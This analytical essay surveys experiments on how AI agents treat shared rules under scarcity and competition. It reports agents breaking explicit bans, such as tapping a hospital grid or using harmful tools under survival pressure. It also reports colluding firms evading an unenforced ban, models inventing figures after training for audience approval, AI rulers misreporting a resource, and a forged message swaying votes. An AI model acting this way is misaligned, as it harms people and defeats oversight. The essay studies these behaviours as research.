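One part of the experiment came closer to testing obedience. Rehm showed voters a law that would remove a named boat, and told some of them that the fishery allowed removal only after a documented offence, public evidence of it and an earlier warning. The law met none of these conditions. Support for removing another boat fell from 50.0% to 22.5%. Telling voters instead that the removed agent would not survive lowered support only to 39.6%, so the procedural rule affected the models' votes more than the prospect of another agent's death did. On the smallest lake, longer reasoning increased support for removing a boat in general, but not when the rule prohibited it.

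Even so, more than a fifth of the votes supported a removal that the rule forbade. Those votes are the closest thing to rejection in Rehm's results. But the ballot also stated that the law had passed its technical checks, which some voters may have taken to mean that it was allowed.

### Rules that do not suit the lake

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares how AI agents fish a harsh lake, where fish multiply slowly, and a rich one, where they multiply three times as fast. The agents are not told how today's catch affects tomorrow's stock, so they must infer it from results. Each agent starts with a motto, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Every round, the agents fish, can give up some of their own resources to punish one another,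 and vote on a shared norm written in plain language. A run ends when the fish run out, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

On the harsh lake, the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they began with conservation mottos, while the smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their motto. On the rich lake, smaller models with conservation mottos sometimes caught too little and starved even though the fish stock was healthy. They often lasted longer with selfish mottos. GPT-4o hardly changed its norm and lasted about 30 rounds, while DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its norm and often reached the 50-round limit.

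Like Rehm's voters, an agent that starves because its norm is too strict is stuck with a rule that no longer suits the circumstances and that nobody changes in time. A procedure for changing rules helped. When Gupta and colleagues switched off parts of the system, groups that could vote on a norm but not see how others were faring lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could watch each other but not vote and 16.2 for groups that could do neither.

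In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) deduct energy from each agent for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Larger models use more energy per token, so 1,000 tokens use 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. Five agents earn energy by answering exam questions and shut down when they run out, unless another agent donates some.

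Halving the supply of questions, from twelve a day to six, hurt the smaller models less than Hansen and colleagues expected. The shortage was mild, since six questions still left one for each agent. In a separate experiment, the agents rarely sabotaged each other when given the option, but they had the full twelve questions, so the result doesn't show how they would behave in a shortage. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, some of their advice to one another was self-serving. None of this behaviour broke a law, because the agents' society has no laws beyond the mechanics of the game.

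### Breaking an explicit ban

A direct test of whether an agent rejects a rule needs a rule that the agent knows, can follow and could gain by breaking. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) introduces such a test, called DECIDE-SIM. Four copies of the same model must stay powered for 13 turns, and each uses 1 unit of power a turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a grid that yields 10 units at once. Their prompt describes the grid as the power supply for hospitals and homes, and includes the rule "Using this resource is forbidden as it directly harms humans".

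In the scarce version, all four agents can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the two richer versions, they start with enough power to last the game without taking any. An agent that taps the grid therefore meets the test for rejection in every version. This is true even in the scarce version after the others have drained the battery, because the agent can still obey.

Several models broke the ban on tapping the grid more often when power was scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. A version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason went from 18.0 to 21.0. But both models also broke the ban many times per run when they had no need to, so scarcity can't be the main reason they broke it.

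Five of the eleven models changed their behaviour significantly with the supply of power. One of them, Gemini Flash 1.5 8B, almost never drew on the grid at any level of supply, so the change can't have mattered much. Claude 3.5 Haiku also kept to the ban even when power was short. Fewer than half of the agents run by the models that obeyed lasted the 13 turns, which Mohammadi and Yavari blame on poor battery management and a failure to share.

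The ban is a minimal governing system, a single sentence that the experimenters wrote without the agents' input and that nobody enforces. Tapping the grid shows that a model will break such a rule, but it doesn't show how the model would treat a law that its own group had passed.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tests a similar choice on a much larger scale, with 5,874 tasks. The agent has two tools meant to complete its task. Its instructions warn it against using one of them and describe the harm that tool would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can obey only by leaving the task unfinished. The researchers then apply one of six kinds of pressure: scarce resources, limited time, money, a threat to the model's own survival, the chance of more power, or cues about whether anyone is evaluating it.

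All six kinds of pressure made the models choose the harmful tool more often, though which kind had the most effect varied by model family. A lack of resources is one of several pressures that can lead a model to break a rule. Of the four models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to use the harmful tool, with a score of 79.0% under pressure, and OpenAI's o3 was the least likely.

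*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes shortages like these as cases in which compliance becomes infeasible, for example when an agent has too little time left to both run a safety check and finish its job. But the agent can still comply by running the check and missing the deadline, so if it skips the check, it has rejected the rule.

### Older and newer models

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. Mohammadi and Yavari tested nothing newer than o4-mini, and the best models in Gupta and colleagues' fishery were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Hansen and colleagues used only small models that run on local hardware. Rehm's eight models are the most capable set to have faced a fatal shortage in these studies, but most are the smaller or cheaper models in their families. It is unknown whether the strongest current models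 behave the same way.

Newer models seem better at ordinary conservation. In 2024, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o kept the GovSim fishery going for twelve months in every run. In 2026, Rehm's models kept a lake of the same size going for twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs without any laws, even though their boats could also starve. On the smallest lake the figure was 20.0%, so the improvement has so far not carried over to a resource that can't support everybody.

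More reasoning might close that gap, as it partly did in Rehm's study. But other studies Rehm cites found that stronger reasoners cooperate less in games of this kind, so it is hard to predict whether the gap will narrow or widen in the next models.

### Are the agents playing a part?

Even if every number above is accurate, the agents may have been continuing a familiar story about starving fishers or failing batteries rather than trying to survive.

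The best evidence on this objection comes from the same vote in which Rehm tested the procedural rule. Each voter saw a law that would remove one named boat, either alone or after a short note. On the smallest lake, 34% voted for their own removal without a note. This rose to 91% with a note praising sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% with a note telling the agent to put its own survival first. Rehm's abstract attributes the swing to a single sentence, but each note is a paragraph. The communal note also endorses removal laws and promises a reward for sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound on what framing can do.

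Factual notes had much less effect than the communal note, which raised agents' support for their own removal by 36 percentage points. Explaining how the lake could collapse raised it by 6 points, averaged over the three lakes, as did saying that the removed agent would go on to succeed in another trade. As the objection predicts, the agents responded far more to being told what to want than to being told what would happen.

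Role-playing alone doesn't easily explain the results on the full lake, where the communal note changed almost nothing. An agent that was merely playing the martyr should have volunteered to leave there too, even though its departure would have saved nobody. Even without a note, agents' support for their own removal rose from 4% on the full lake to 34% on the smallest. The votes depended on whether the sacrifice would achieve anything as well as on the role. A sceptic can reply that the prompt for the smallest lake stated that four boats were feasible and five were not, which made the expected answer obvious.

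The other experiments favour the sceptic. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but left the descriptions and warnings unchanged, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The new names should not have affected a model that was weighing consequences.

Mohammadi and Yavari added a simulated conscience to DECIDE-SIM. After an agent tapped the grid, its next input could include a statement that it felt strong guilt and an impulse to make amends. In the scarce version, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of tapping the grid fell from 69% to 15%. The guilt reaches the model as a sentence in its input, and a model that plays whatever part it is given would respond the same way, though Mohammadi and Yavari present the result as self-regulation from within. For Gemini, putting similar directives in the opening prompt worked almost as well, with 8.5 taps per run compared with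 8.2 under the simulated conscience. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the directives worked much less well, with 20.8 taps per run compared with 6.9.

*Survival Games* (2025) varies the instructions given to a robot that shares scarce food with two simulated humans. The robot is told either to keep everyone alive or to put its own survival first. According to Mohammadi and Yavari, the paper found that models are easily manipulated through the prompt.

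GovSim provides a better test because its fishery, pasture and river scenarios have different stories but the same equations. GPT-4 kept the fishery going for all twelve months, but the pasture for only 2.0 and the river for 5.8. Claude 3 Opus lasted 10.2 months on the pasture and 1.0 on the river. An agent that understood its situation and pursued its own interest should have done about equally well in all three. But these gaps don't prove that the models were following a plot. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, fish, while the pasture involves two, sheep and grass, so the models may have been confused.

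The agents' behaviour matters even if they are playing parts. Agents at work are also given a role and a description of their circumstances, and an agent that empties a lake while playing a part does the same damage. But the objection does limit what the percentages mean. Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 31.3 taps per run under one prompt and 20.8 under another.

Whoever writes the text an agent reads may also influence how it votes. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash vote to remove a boat from the full lake, although no boat needed to leave. The most effective message was a forged official correction claiming that the lake was failing, that the boat's owner had agreed to leave and that support was waiting. The forgery raised the number of votes for removal from 3 of 40, with a neutral message, to 37.

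## How competition between agents weakens shared rules

Skippers may break a catch limit because fish are scarce. A prize for the biggest catch gives each of them another reason to break it, and that reason would remain even if the lake had more fish.

### A prize on a full lake

Suppose the council bans night fishing and offers a prize, *V*, for the season's biggest catch. Two equally skilled skippers compete for it. If both obey the ban, or both break it, each has an even chance of winning. If only one fishes at night, her chance rises by *a* and her rival's falls by the same amount. The council catches a night fisher with probability *π* and fines her *F*, but lets her keep the prize if she wins it. The ban holds if her average gain from breaking it is no more than the expected fine:

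*aV* ≤ *πF*.

With a prize of 100, an advantage of 0.2 and a fine of 50, a fisher gains 20 by fishing at night, and the council has to catch at least 40% of night fishers to deter her. If the prize doubles, the gain is 40 and the council has to catch 80%. Once the prize exceeds 250, the gain is larger than the fine, and even certain detection would not deter her.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the council catches only 30%. The table shows what a skipper can expect to earn.

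| | Rival obeys | Rival fishes at night |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper obeys | 50 | 30 |
| Skipper fishes at night | 55 | 35 |

She earns 5 more by fishing at night, whatever her rival does. The same is true of her rival, so both break the ban and each expects 35 instead of 50. Neither gains an advantage, and both risk the fine. Both would be better off if the council patrolled more.

This calculation depends on the gap between winning and losing, which has little to do with the total to be shared. If the winner gets 100 and the runner-up gets 60, the gap is only 40, and the council needs to catch 16% of night fishers. The council could also take the prize away from a winner who cheated. Against an honest rival, a night fisher then wins only if she comes first and escapes detection, a chance of 0.7 × (1 − *π*). If the council catches more than about 29% of night fishers, this is worse than the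 even chance she would have by obeying, however large the prize and even without a fine.

### When owners copy the winners

Rule-breaking can also spread without anyone weighing a prize against a fine, because users tend to keep the agents that win and developers may train the next version on whatever worked best. Suppose programs control the boats and 1% of the programs fish at night. Each round, the programs compete in random pairs, and the loser's owner replaces it with a copy of the winner. A night fisher beats an obedient program 70% of the time. On average, night fishers become a majority in the fourteenth round and make up 96% of the fleet by the twentieth, even though no program has changed its behaviour or decided to reject anything.

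A fine does nothing to stop this if owners look only at who won. Disqualification stops it if the council catches more than 29% of the cheats, because an obedient program then wins most of its contests with night fishers.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a similar kind of selection by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

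They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the share of texts GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Invented figures in speeches | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
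| Populist language in speeches | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Invented figures in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, though most stayed small. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. That is about 32 extra posts, too many to put down to chance. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased only from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance, and its pitches hardly sold better after training. Llama invented fewer figures in its posts after training, even though readers liked the posts more.

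The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by traits such as age and income, misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average, but invented figures in speeches did not.

Some of these problems don't break the models' instructions. For example, a speech can use populist language and still be faithful to the candidate's biography. Inventing a figure is a clearer breach. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post put the number at 80.

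Selection explains these breaches without assuming that the models decided to reject their instructions. The simulated readers never saw the source, so they could not penalise an invented fact, and training reinforced whatever they preferred. El and Zou note that real users might do better because they have outside knowledge. But people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Some of the increase may come from the training itself and not from the readers' choices, which could be tested by training a model on versions picked at random.

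### A written ban and a ban with fines

In the prize model, a rule without a penalty fails whenever breaking it brings any advantage. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written ban with an enforced one in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, make two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price falls as the firms make more of it. Economists call this Cournot competition. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs.

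If each firm independently tries to maximize its own profit, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, sells both at about $63 and earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to $70, and each earns $1,800 a round at the customers' expense.

Either firm could then raise its profit to $2,000 for one round by also making 20 units of the other's product. The division therefore lasts only if each firm expects to lose by breaking it, just as the skippers keep to a catch limit because they fear that exceeding it would end it. By the same calculation, the division can last if each firm's weight on the next round is at least 0.36. Firms that divide the market are following an unspoken rule that breaks the public one.

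This market differs from the contest on the lake because the firms are told to maximise profit, not to beat each other, and they break the rule by competing less. The experiment is evidence about rules that limit profit, a broader problem than rivalry for first place.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same model ran both firms in half the runs, and different models ran them in the rest. One condition had no rule. In another, every prompt banned collusion, dividing the market and holding back output to raise prices. The prompts also included a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but there was no penalty for breaking the ban.

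In the third condition, a program checked the firms' public output for signs of collusion. A suspected firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and, as a last resort, a suspension of, for example, five rounds. It could regain good standing by spreading its output across both products. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised than independent firms would.

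| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The difference between no rule and a written ban could easily be chance. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than with no rule (2.93). Enforcement lowered the average for every model and every pair of models.

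The fines could outweigh the gain from dividing the market, which is worth about $356 a round to each firm. The lowest fine, 35%, takes $630 from a profit of $1,800, so it outweighs the gain if the firm pays it in at least 57% of rounds. For a 100% fine, the threshold is 20%. But the threat of penalties was seldom enough by itself, and the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Most of the improvement probably came from firms that changed course after a warning or a fine.

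Firms that divided the market despite the written ban nearly meet the test for rejection, because the ban was in their prompt and they could have followed it. But the ban also included an instruction to choose the quantities that would maximise the firm's own profit, and a firm that gradually moved towards its cheaper product may have been following that instruction. The firms could not send each other messages, so there is no record of an agreement, and collusion was inferred from the pattern of output. It is safer to conclude that the firms ignored an unenforced and somewhat ambiguous rule than that they rejected the authority behind it.

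Besides imposing penalties, the enforced condition sent each firm a notice every round that told it where it stood and advised it to diversify. Some firms may therefore have improved because they finally understood what the rule required. A fourth condition, with the advice but no fines, would separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines. The monitor and the final score also relied on similar measures of specialisation, so a firm that learned to stay just below the monitor's thresholds would look better than it was. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

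*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes sanctions from the features that make them interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. The market experiment combined clear notices, rising fines and a way back to good standing, so it can't show which of them mattered. It also didn't measure whether the firms considered the penalties legitimate.

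The idea behind the experiment comes from a companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that neither training nor written instructions can guarantee good conduct from capable agents, because an agent may form goals its developers did not intend and treat safety rules as obstacles. Even agents that behave well alone may collude when they interact. The paper therefore proposes a "governance graph", a public map of each agent's possible standings, the evidence that moves it from one to another, and the rewards or penalties attached. This is meant to make obedience the agent's best choice whatever its goals are.

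The written ban's failure supports part of this argument, but an agent clever enough to deceive its developers may also deceive the monitor. In the prize model, concealment lowers *π*, so penalties have to rise to compensate, and no penalty deters an agent that expects never to be caught.

### Crowding where there is no rule

Competing agents can do damage without breaking any rule. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven small language models that share a limited resource, as electric cars share charging points. Each round, every agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If the resource can serve every agent that tries, those agents each gain a point and the others each lose one. If too many try, the scores are reversed.

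The models are GPT-2 and others of similar size. Each receives only a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, with no description of the game, and predicts the next number. Separate software, which is given the capacity, uses this prediction to calculate how likely it is that there will be room. Some agents usually act on the forecast, and others usually do the opposite. In the more sophisticated versions, agents adjust this tendency as they go, and in the most sophisticated one they also form groups with agents of similar tendencies.

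Groups usually formed within about 50 rounds, most often two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Whether they helped depended on capacity. In a version with fifteen agents, grouping cut the rate of overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six, and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for ten. Johnson attributes this to the tendency of agents in a group to act together. When room is short, splitting a crowd of seven into groups of three limits how many rush in at once. When there is plenty, the groups make demand more uneven than if the agents acted more independently.

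Johnson also found that the simplest agents caused the least overload when capacity was scarce. With room for only one agent, the grouped agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds. The simplest agents each decide independently and at random, with a one-in-seven chance of trying to use the resource. By calculation, they would overload it about 26% of the time. This comparison favors them, because Johnson set their probability to match the capacity, in effect giving them the right rate in advance.

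In the same version, agents that followed the forecast won 84.2% of rounds, which Johnson compares to the tribal dominance in *Lord of the Flies*. The scoring suggests a less dramatic explanation. Agents that hold back win when a round is overloaded, so most of these agents' points came from staying away from a crowded resource, which would still have left them with nowhere to charge their cars in those rounds.

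This is a failure to coordinate rather than a rejection of rules, because no rule limited who could use the resource and the agents did not know how much of it there was. A rota might have prevented it, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have kept to one. It also doesn't show that agents form groups on their own, since Johnson programmed the mechanism that sorts them.

### When competing agents keep to the rules

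Competition often changes how agents play without leading them to cheat. *House Rules*, another paper from ICML 2026, varies the rules of a small economy in which LLM agents enter a poker tournament, trade code and talk in a public chat. When the scoring depended on finishing position, 19 of 291 agent-runs showed extreme "laddering", compared with about 0.76 expected by chance. Laddering is legal in poker, and usually means playing cautiously to outlast other players and finish higher.

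The trading rules also affected how much the agents bought. The agents made 12.2 purchases in three hours with public reviews and only 2.5 without them, although their prompt encouraged cooperation in both cases. When buyers no longer had to give up anything to pay the seller, purchases rose to 32.0. In one case, an agent that could see which model family the others belonged to invited others from its own family to coordinate, and got no reply. These results show that competing agents respond strongly to scoring and payment, but the agents broke no rule by buying less code.

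A rule can also remove the advantage of lying. In a matching market, such as one that assigns pupils to schools, participants list their preferences and a procedure matches them. The procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can get a better match by lying about their preferences. In the prize model, this makes *a* zero, so honest participants do as well as liars even if nobody checks. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that under strategy-proof procedures, LLM agents' matches came closer to what the designer intended.

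Competition can even support a standard if customers can find out who meets it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a market with six sellers and six buyers. A good product costs a seller 1 to make, and a poor one costs nothing. Buyers can pay 3 for a customised product or 1 for a standard one. A seller who delivers a good customised product earns 2, and one who secretly delivers a poor one earns 3. But a customised product is worth its price only if it is good, so buyers who expect poor quality do better to choose the standard version, which earns the seller at most 1.

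With no reviews, the seller can cheat each new buyer. When buyers post reviews that everyone can read, a seller who cheats gains 1 today and can lose 1 on every later sale. These reviews left buyers and sellers better off overall with most of the models tested, though GPT-4o-mini did about equally well without them. The simulated readers in El and Zou's experiment had no such reviews and no other way to tell which pitch was true.

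## Why agents obey rules that cost them something

The firms in the simulated market mostly ignored a written ban until a program began to fine them. People don't always need fines to behave honestly. The Thai rice farmers lied only a little, although nobody could have caught them. But their honesty was a private matter, whereas a governing system needs people to give something up because a council, a court or a police force tells them to. The usual explanation of why they do is legitimacy.

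### What legitimacy is worth

A self-interested skipper breaks the catch limit when her gain, *b*, exceeds the expected fine, *p* × *s*. If she also accepts the council's authority, she will give up something to obey it. Call the most she will give up *ℓ*. She then breaks the limit only when

*b* > *p* × *s* + *ℓ*.

Suppose, as before, that the extra fish are worth 2 to her and the expected fine is 1.5. The fine alone won't stop her, but she obeys if *ℓ* is at least 0.5. In a lean season the same fish might keep her in business and be worth 4, and *ℓ* would then have to be at least 2.5. So a skipper who starts cheating in a shortage may respect the council as much as before, but she now gives up more by obeying it. On Raz's account, she would not weigh the fish against the council's authority at all, so *ℓ* describes her behavior rather than her reasoning.

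Skippers should accept a limit more readily if they had a say in setting it, if the council hears both sides before fining anyone, if it has kept the lake full in the past, and if its own members stay within the limit. Tyler's work is mostly about fair procedures, but in their African survey, Levi, Sacks and Tyler also considered whether people thought their government trustworthy, in both its motives and its performance. People who thought it trustworthy and its procedures fair were more willing to defer to the authorities. A shortage could therefore lower *ℓ*, because skippers may blame the council for the empty lake.

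The content of a rule also affects whether people obey it. *The People versus Behavioral Science* (2026) distinguishes procedural legitimacy from substantive legitimacy, which a rule has when it fits people's own morals and preferences. It also describes a general sense of duty to obey the law, which can keep people complying with rules they disagree with. Of the three, this duty matters most in explaining why people obey rules that require sacrifice, since people who already agree with a rule usually give up less by following it.

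An authority can lose legitimacy by punishing people for something the public approves of. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports five experiments on this. In the first, which had more than 500 participants, those who morally agreed with the punished act supported the punishment less and said they were more willing to do the same. Across the experiments, agreement with the act affected the punisher's perceived legitimacy more than the fairness of the procedure did. A council that fines a skipper for catching extra fish to feed a hungry neighbour might therefore lose more respect than one that fines someone without a hearing for fishing at night.

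### Respect, fear and the example of others

A skipper may keep to the limit more because she fears the fine than because she respects the council, or because other skippers keep to it. *The People versus Behavioral Science* describes social theories of compliance, which predict that people obey more when they see others obeying or think that others approve of obeying.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to change one factor and keep the others constant. If a usurper takes over the council but the patrols and the neighbours' catches stay the same, only a skipper who cared about legitimacy has a new reason to cheat. If the neighbours start cheating but the council and patrols stay the same, a skipper who was following their example should cheat too.

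Much of the evidence that legitimacy leads people to obey rules comes from surveys, which can't hold other factors constant. A 2025 review, *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement*, describes a study of New Yorkers by Sunshine and Tyler in which views of police legitimacy influenced behaviour more than the risk of punishment did. In a national survey by Tyler and Jackson, legitimacy influenced whether Americans obeyed the law and the risk of punishment did not. Tyler et al. (2015) favour policing based on consent and note that heavy spending on surveillance and sanctions has had mixed effects.

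But the early studies usually measured legitimacy with a single index that combined trust in the police with a felt obligation to obey the law. People who say they feel obliged to obey the law will probably also say they obey it, so the second answer adds little to the first. Breaking the law may also lead people to think less of the police, rather than the reverse. And a survey of the general public includes many people who are seldom tempted to commit a crime, so the risk of punishment has little crime to deter.

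### Helping or hindering an enforcer

Suppose the council's inspector boards a boat to collect a fine, and the other skippers can either help him or get in his way. Their choice is better evidence of his legitimacy than the reaction of the skipper he fines, because nobody likes paying a fine and the other skippers have less at stake.

Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, built an experiment on this idea. Players acting as citizens decided how much to contribute to a public good. A player acting as the authority could then choose one citizen to punish, and the other citizens could help or hinder the authority. The researchers used that choice to measure the authority's legitimacy by what people did instead of what they said.

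Researchers compared authorities on a fixed salary with authorities who personally gained from the penalties. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, citizens saw the salaried authority as more legitimate when its decisions were highly transparent, even after the researchers controlled for material incentives. Fear can't easily explain that result, since how an enforcer is paid doesn't change what he can do to a bystander. It fits the idea that people respect a ruler who doesn't profit from ruling.

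The experiment measures support for an authority's use of force. Any governing system needs that support, but obeying a rule against one's own interests is a harder test. A skipper who helps the inspector fine her neighbour might still refuse to pay the same fine herself.

### Does legitimacy survive hardship?

A ruler needs legitimacy most when obedience requires sacrifice, but experiments seldom vary both legitimacy and the size of the sacrifice. *Legitimacy of Authority and Protest Actions in Response to Collective Disadvantages* (Blondé, Iacoviello and colleagues, 2021) comes close. It used three experiments set in a hypothetical workplace to test whether people protest less about a disadvantage to their group when a legitimate authority is responsible for it. But participants who only imagine a loss at work don't lose any income, so their answers can't show how much legitimacy matters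 to people who are actually short of money.

The Ethiopian forest game did impose a loss, though only of points, and reminding people of the local norm seems to have worked about as well after the loss as before. That is mildly encouraging, but the norm came from neighbours, not a ruler. None of these experiments tested the same shortage under both a respected ruler and a despised one.

### Bosses and kings

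A ruler can earn obedience by taking less than he could. In 2011, James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker tested whether people given the power to take from others would hold back. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes their experiment in detail before adapting it for AI agents.

Four players share a pool of $120. In the basic version, they simultaneously take up to $30 each. A player earns a third of what he takes, plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore earns him $1 but reduces each player's share of the pool, including his own, by 75 cents. Each player earns $30 if nobody takes anything and $10 if all four take the maximum.

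In another version, three players choose first and the fourth, the boss, sees what they took before choosing. He has the same $30 limit. A king also goes last but has no limit, so he can take everything the three "peasants" have left. If they leave the whole $120, he earns $40 by taking it all and $30 by taking nothing, so taking it all gains him $10 and costs the peasants $90 in total.

The experimenters recruited 280 people, and each group played once. Nineteen groups played this version with a king. The peasants left an average of $13.41 each out of the $30 they could have taken. (Borah describes $13.41 as the total left in the pool, but the kings took an average of $18.16, which is more than that.) So the typical king faced a pool of about $70 and took roughly a quarter of it. Purely self-interested kings would have taken far more, although a few kings could have taken everything without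 the average showing it.

The kings took much less when the pool came from the players' own money. In that version, each player started with $30 and decided how much to put in. The payoffs were the same, but according to Borah the kings took an average of 63 cents. Perhaps people feel less entitled to money that others have given than to money that was always common property.

The experiment tests how kings behave and how much peasants trust them beforehand. It can't show how peasants respond to a bad king, because they chose first and never played again.

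### AI kings

In Borah's version, called SovSim, the same four agents play for up to 12 rounds, so the peasants can react. Whatever remains in the pool after each round doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is finished. When the pool is full, the group can take $60 ($15 each) every round without depleting it. The peasants can't talk to one another, punish the king, replace him or leave.

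Borah tested eleven models, with one model playing all four parts in each run and five runs in each condition. The table gives the averages for six of them: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In the last condition, the king sees the true size of the pool before each round and tells the peasants any figure he likes.

| Who shares the pool | Runs lasting 12 rounds | Average rounds survived |
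|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 90.0% | 11.5 |
| Three workers and a boss limited to $30 | 46.7% | 8.2 |
| Three peasants and a king with no limit | 23.3% | 4.5 |
| The same, and the king reports the pool's size | 13.3% | 3.8 |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs that lasted to the end was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who reported the size of the pool.

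The collapses in these figures mostly follow from what the rulers took, not from peasants rising against their king. Across the eleven models, the larger the share of the remaining pool the ruler took, the sooner the pool ran out, with a correlation of −0.86. Some of this is arithmetic, since a ruler who takes nearly everything ends the game whatever his subjects do. In the first round with GPT-4o mini, the peasants took just under $15 each, which the pool could sustain. The king then typically took $72.60 of the remaining $76 or so, ending the game before the peasants could object.

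Some subjects even made up for their ruler's greed. In the GPT-5 runs, the boss took about $30 a round, twice a fair share, while the workers took about $9 each. The total, roughly $57, was just within what the pool could replace, and the arrangement lasted all 12 rounds in every run. The workers took too much only in the final round, when there was no future pool to protect. They may have accepted a bad deal for so long because a ruined pool would have been worse, which would explain their restraint even if they didn't think the boss was entitled to so much.

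With a king, GPT-5's peasants behaved less patiently. They took close to a fair share in the first round, but usually took more by the second, after seeing what the king did. In their written reasoning, they often treated cooperation as futile when nothing limited him. This is the closest SovSim comes to subjects withdrawing cooperation from a bad ruler. But no rule limited the peasants to $15, so taking more was not rejection.

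The peasants played by o4-mini don't fit that explanation, because they took about $27 each in the first round, before the king had done anything. They may have expected him to take whatever they left. But o4-mini also exhausted the pool in three of its five runs among equals, so it may just have been greedy or bad at the game.

The limit on the boss preserved the pool better than any king's self-control did, except with GPT-4o, which kept the pool going in every run under either ruler. Across 30 matched pairs of runs, the pool lasted longer under the boss in 22, longer under the king in 1, and equally long in 7. The boss cannot exceed the limit, so it is closer to what Ghoroghi calls regimentation than to Ostrom's graduated penalties, which Borah compares it to.

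Kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which encouraged peasants to take less and left more for the king. The lies made payoffs more unequal, but they shortened the pool's life by less than a round on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

To check whether words such as "king" and "peasant" had led the models to act out a story about tyranny, Borah called the players Agent D and Agent A instead. GPT-4o mini still emptied the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. The words therefore don't explain how those two models behaved, but these were the most extreme cases, and a model nearer the middle might be easier to sway. GPT-4o mini also didn't empty the pool out of ignorance, since it answered every question correctly when Borah asked it to choose a sustainable catch.

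### Submitting to a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lets a ruler emerge from among the agents, whereas in SovSim the experimenter appoints one. Each of the nine agents runs on GPT-3.5 and starts with some land and two days' food. Every day an agent can farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. The victim can resist, or can concede and become the robber's subordinate, expecting protection from other robbers.

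In all four standard runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, many of them with altered settings, robberies fell from 39.1% of all actions before this point to 3.7% after it, and farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%. Dai and colleagues compare this with Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century argument that people would escape a war of all against all by submitting to an absolute sovereign.

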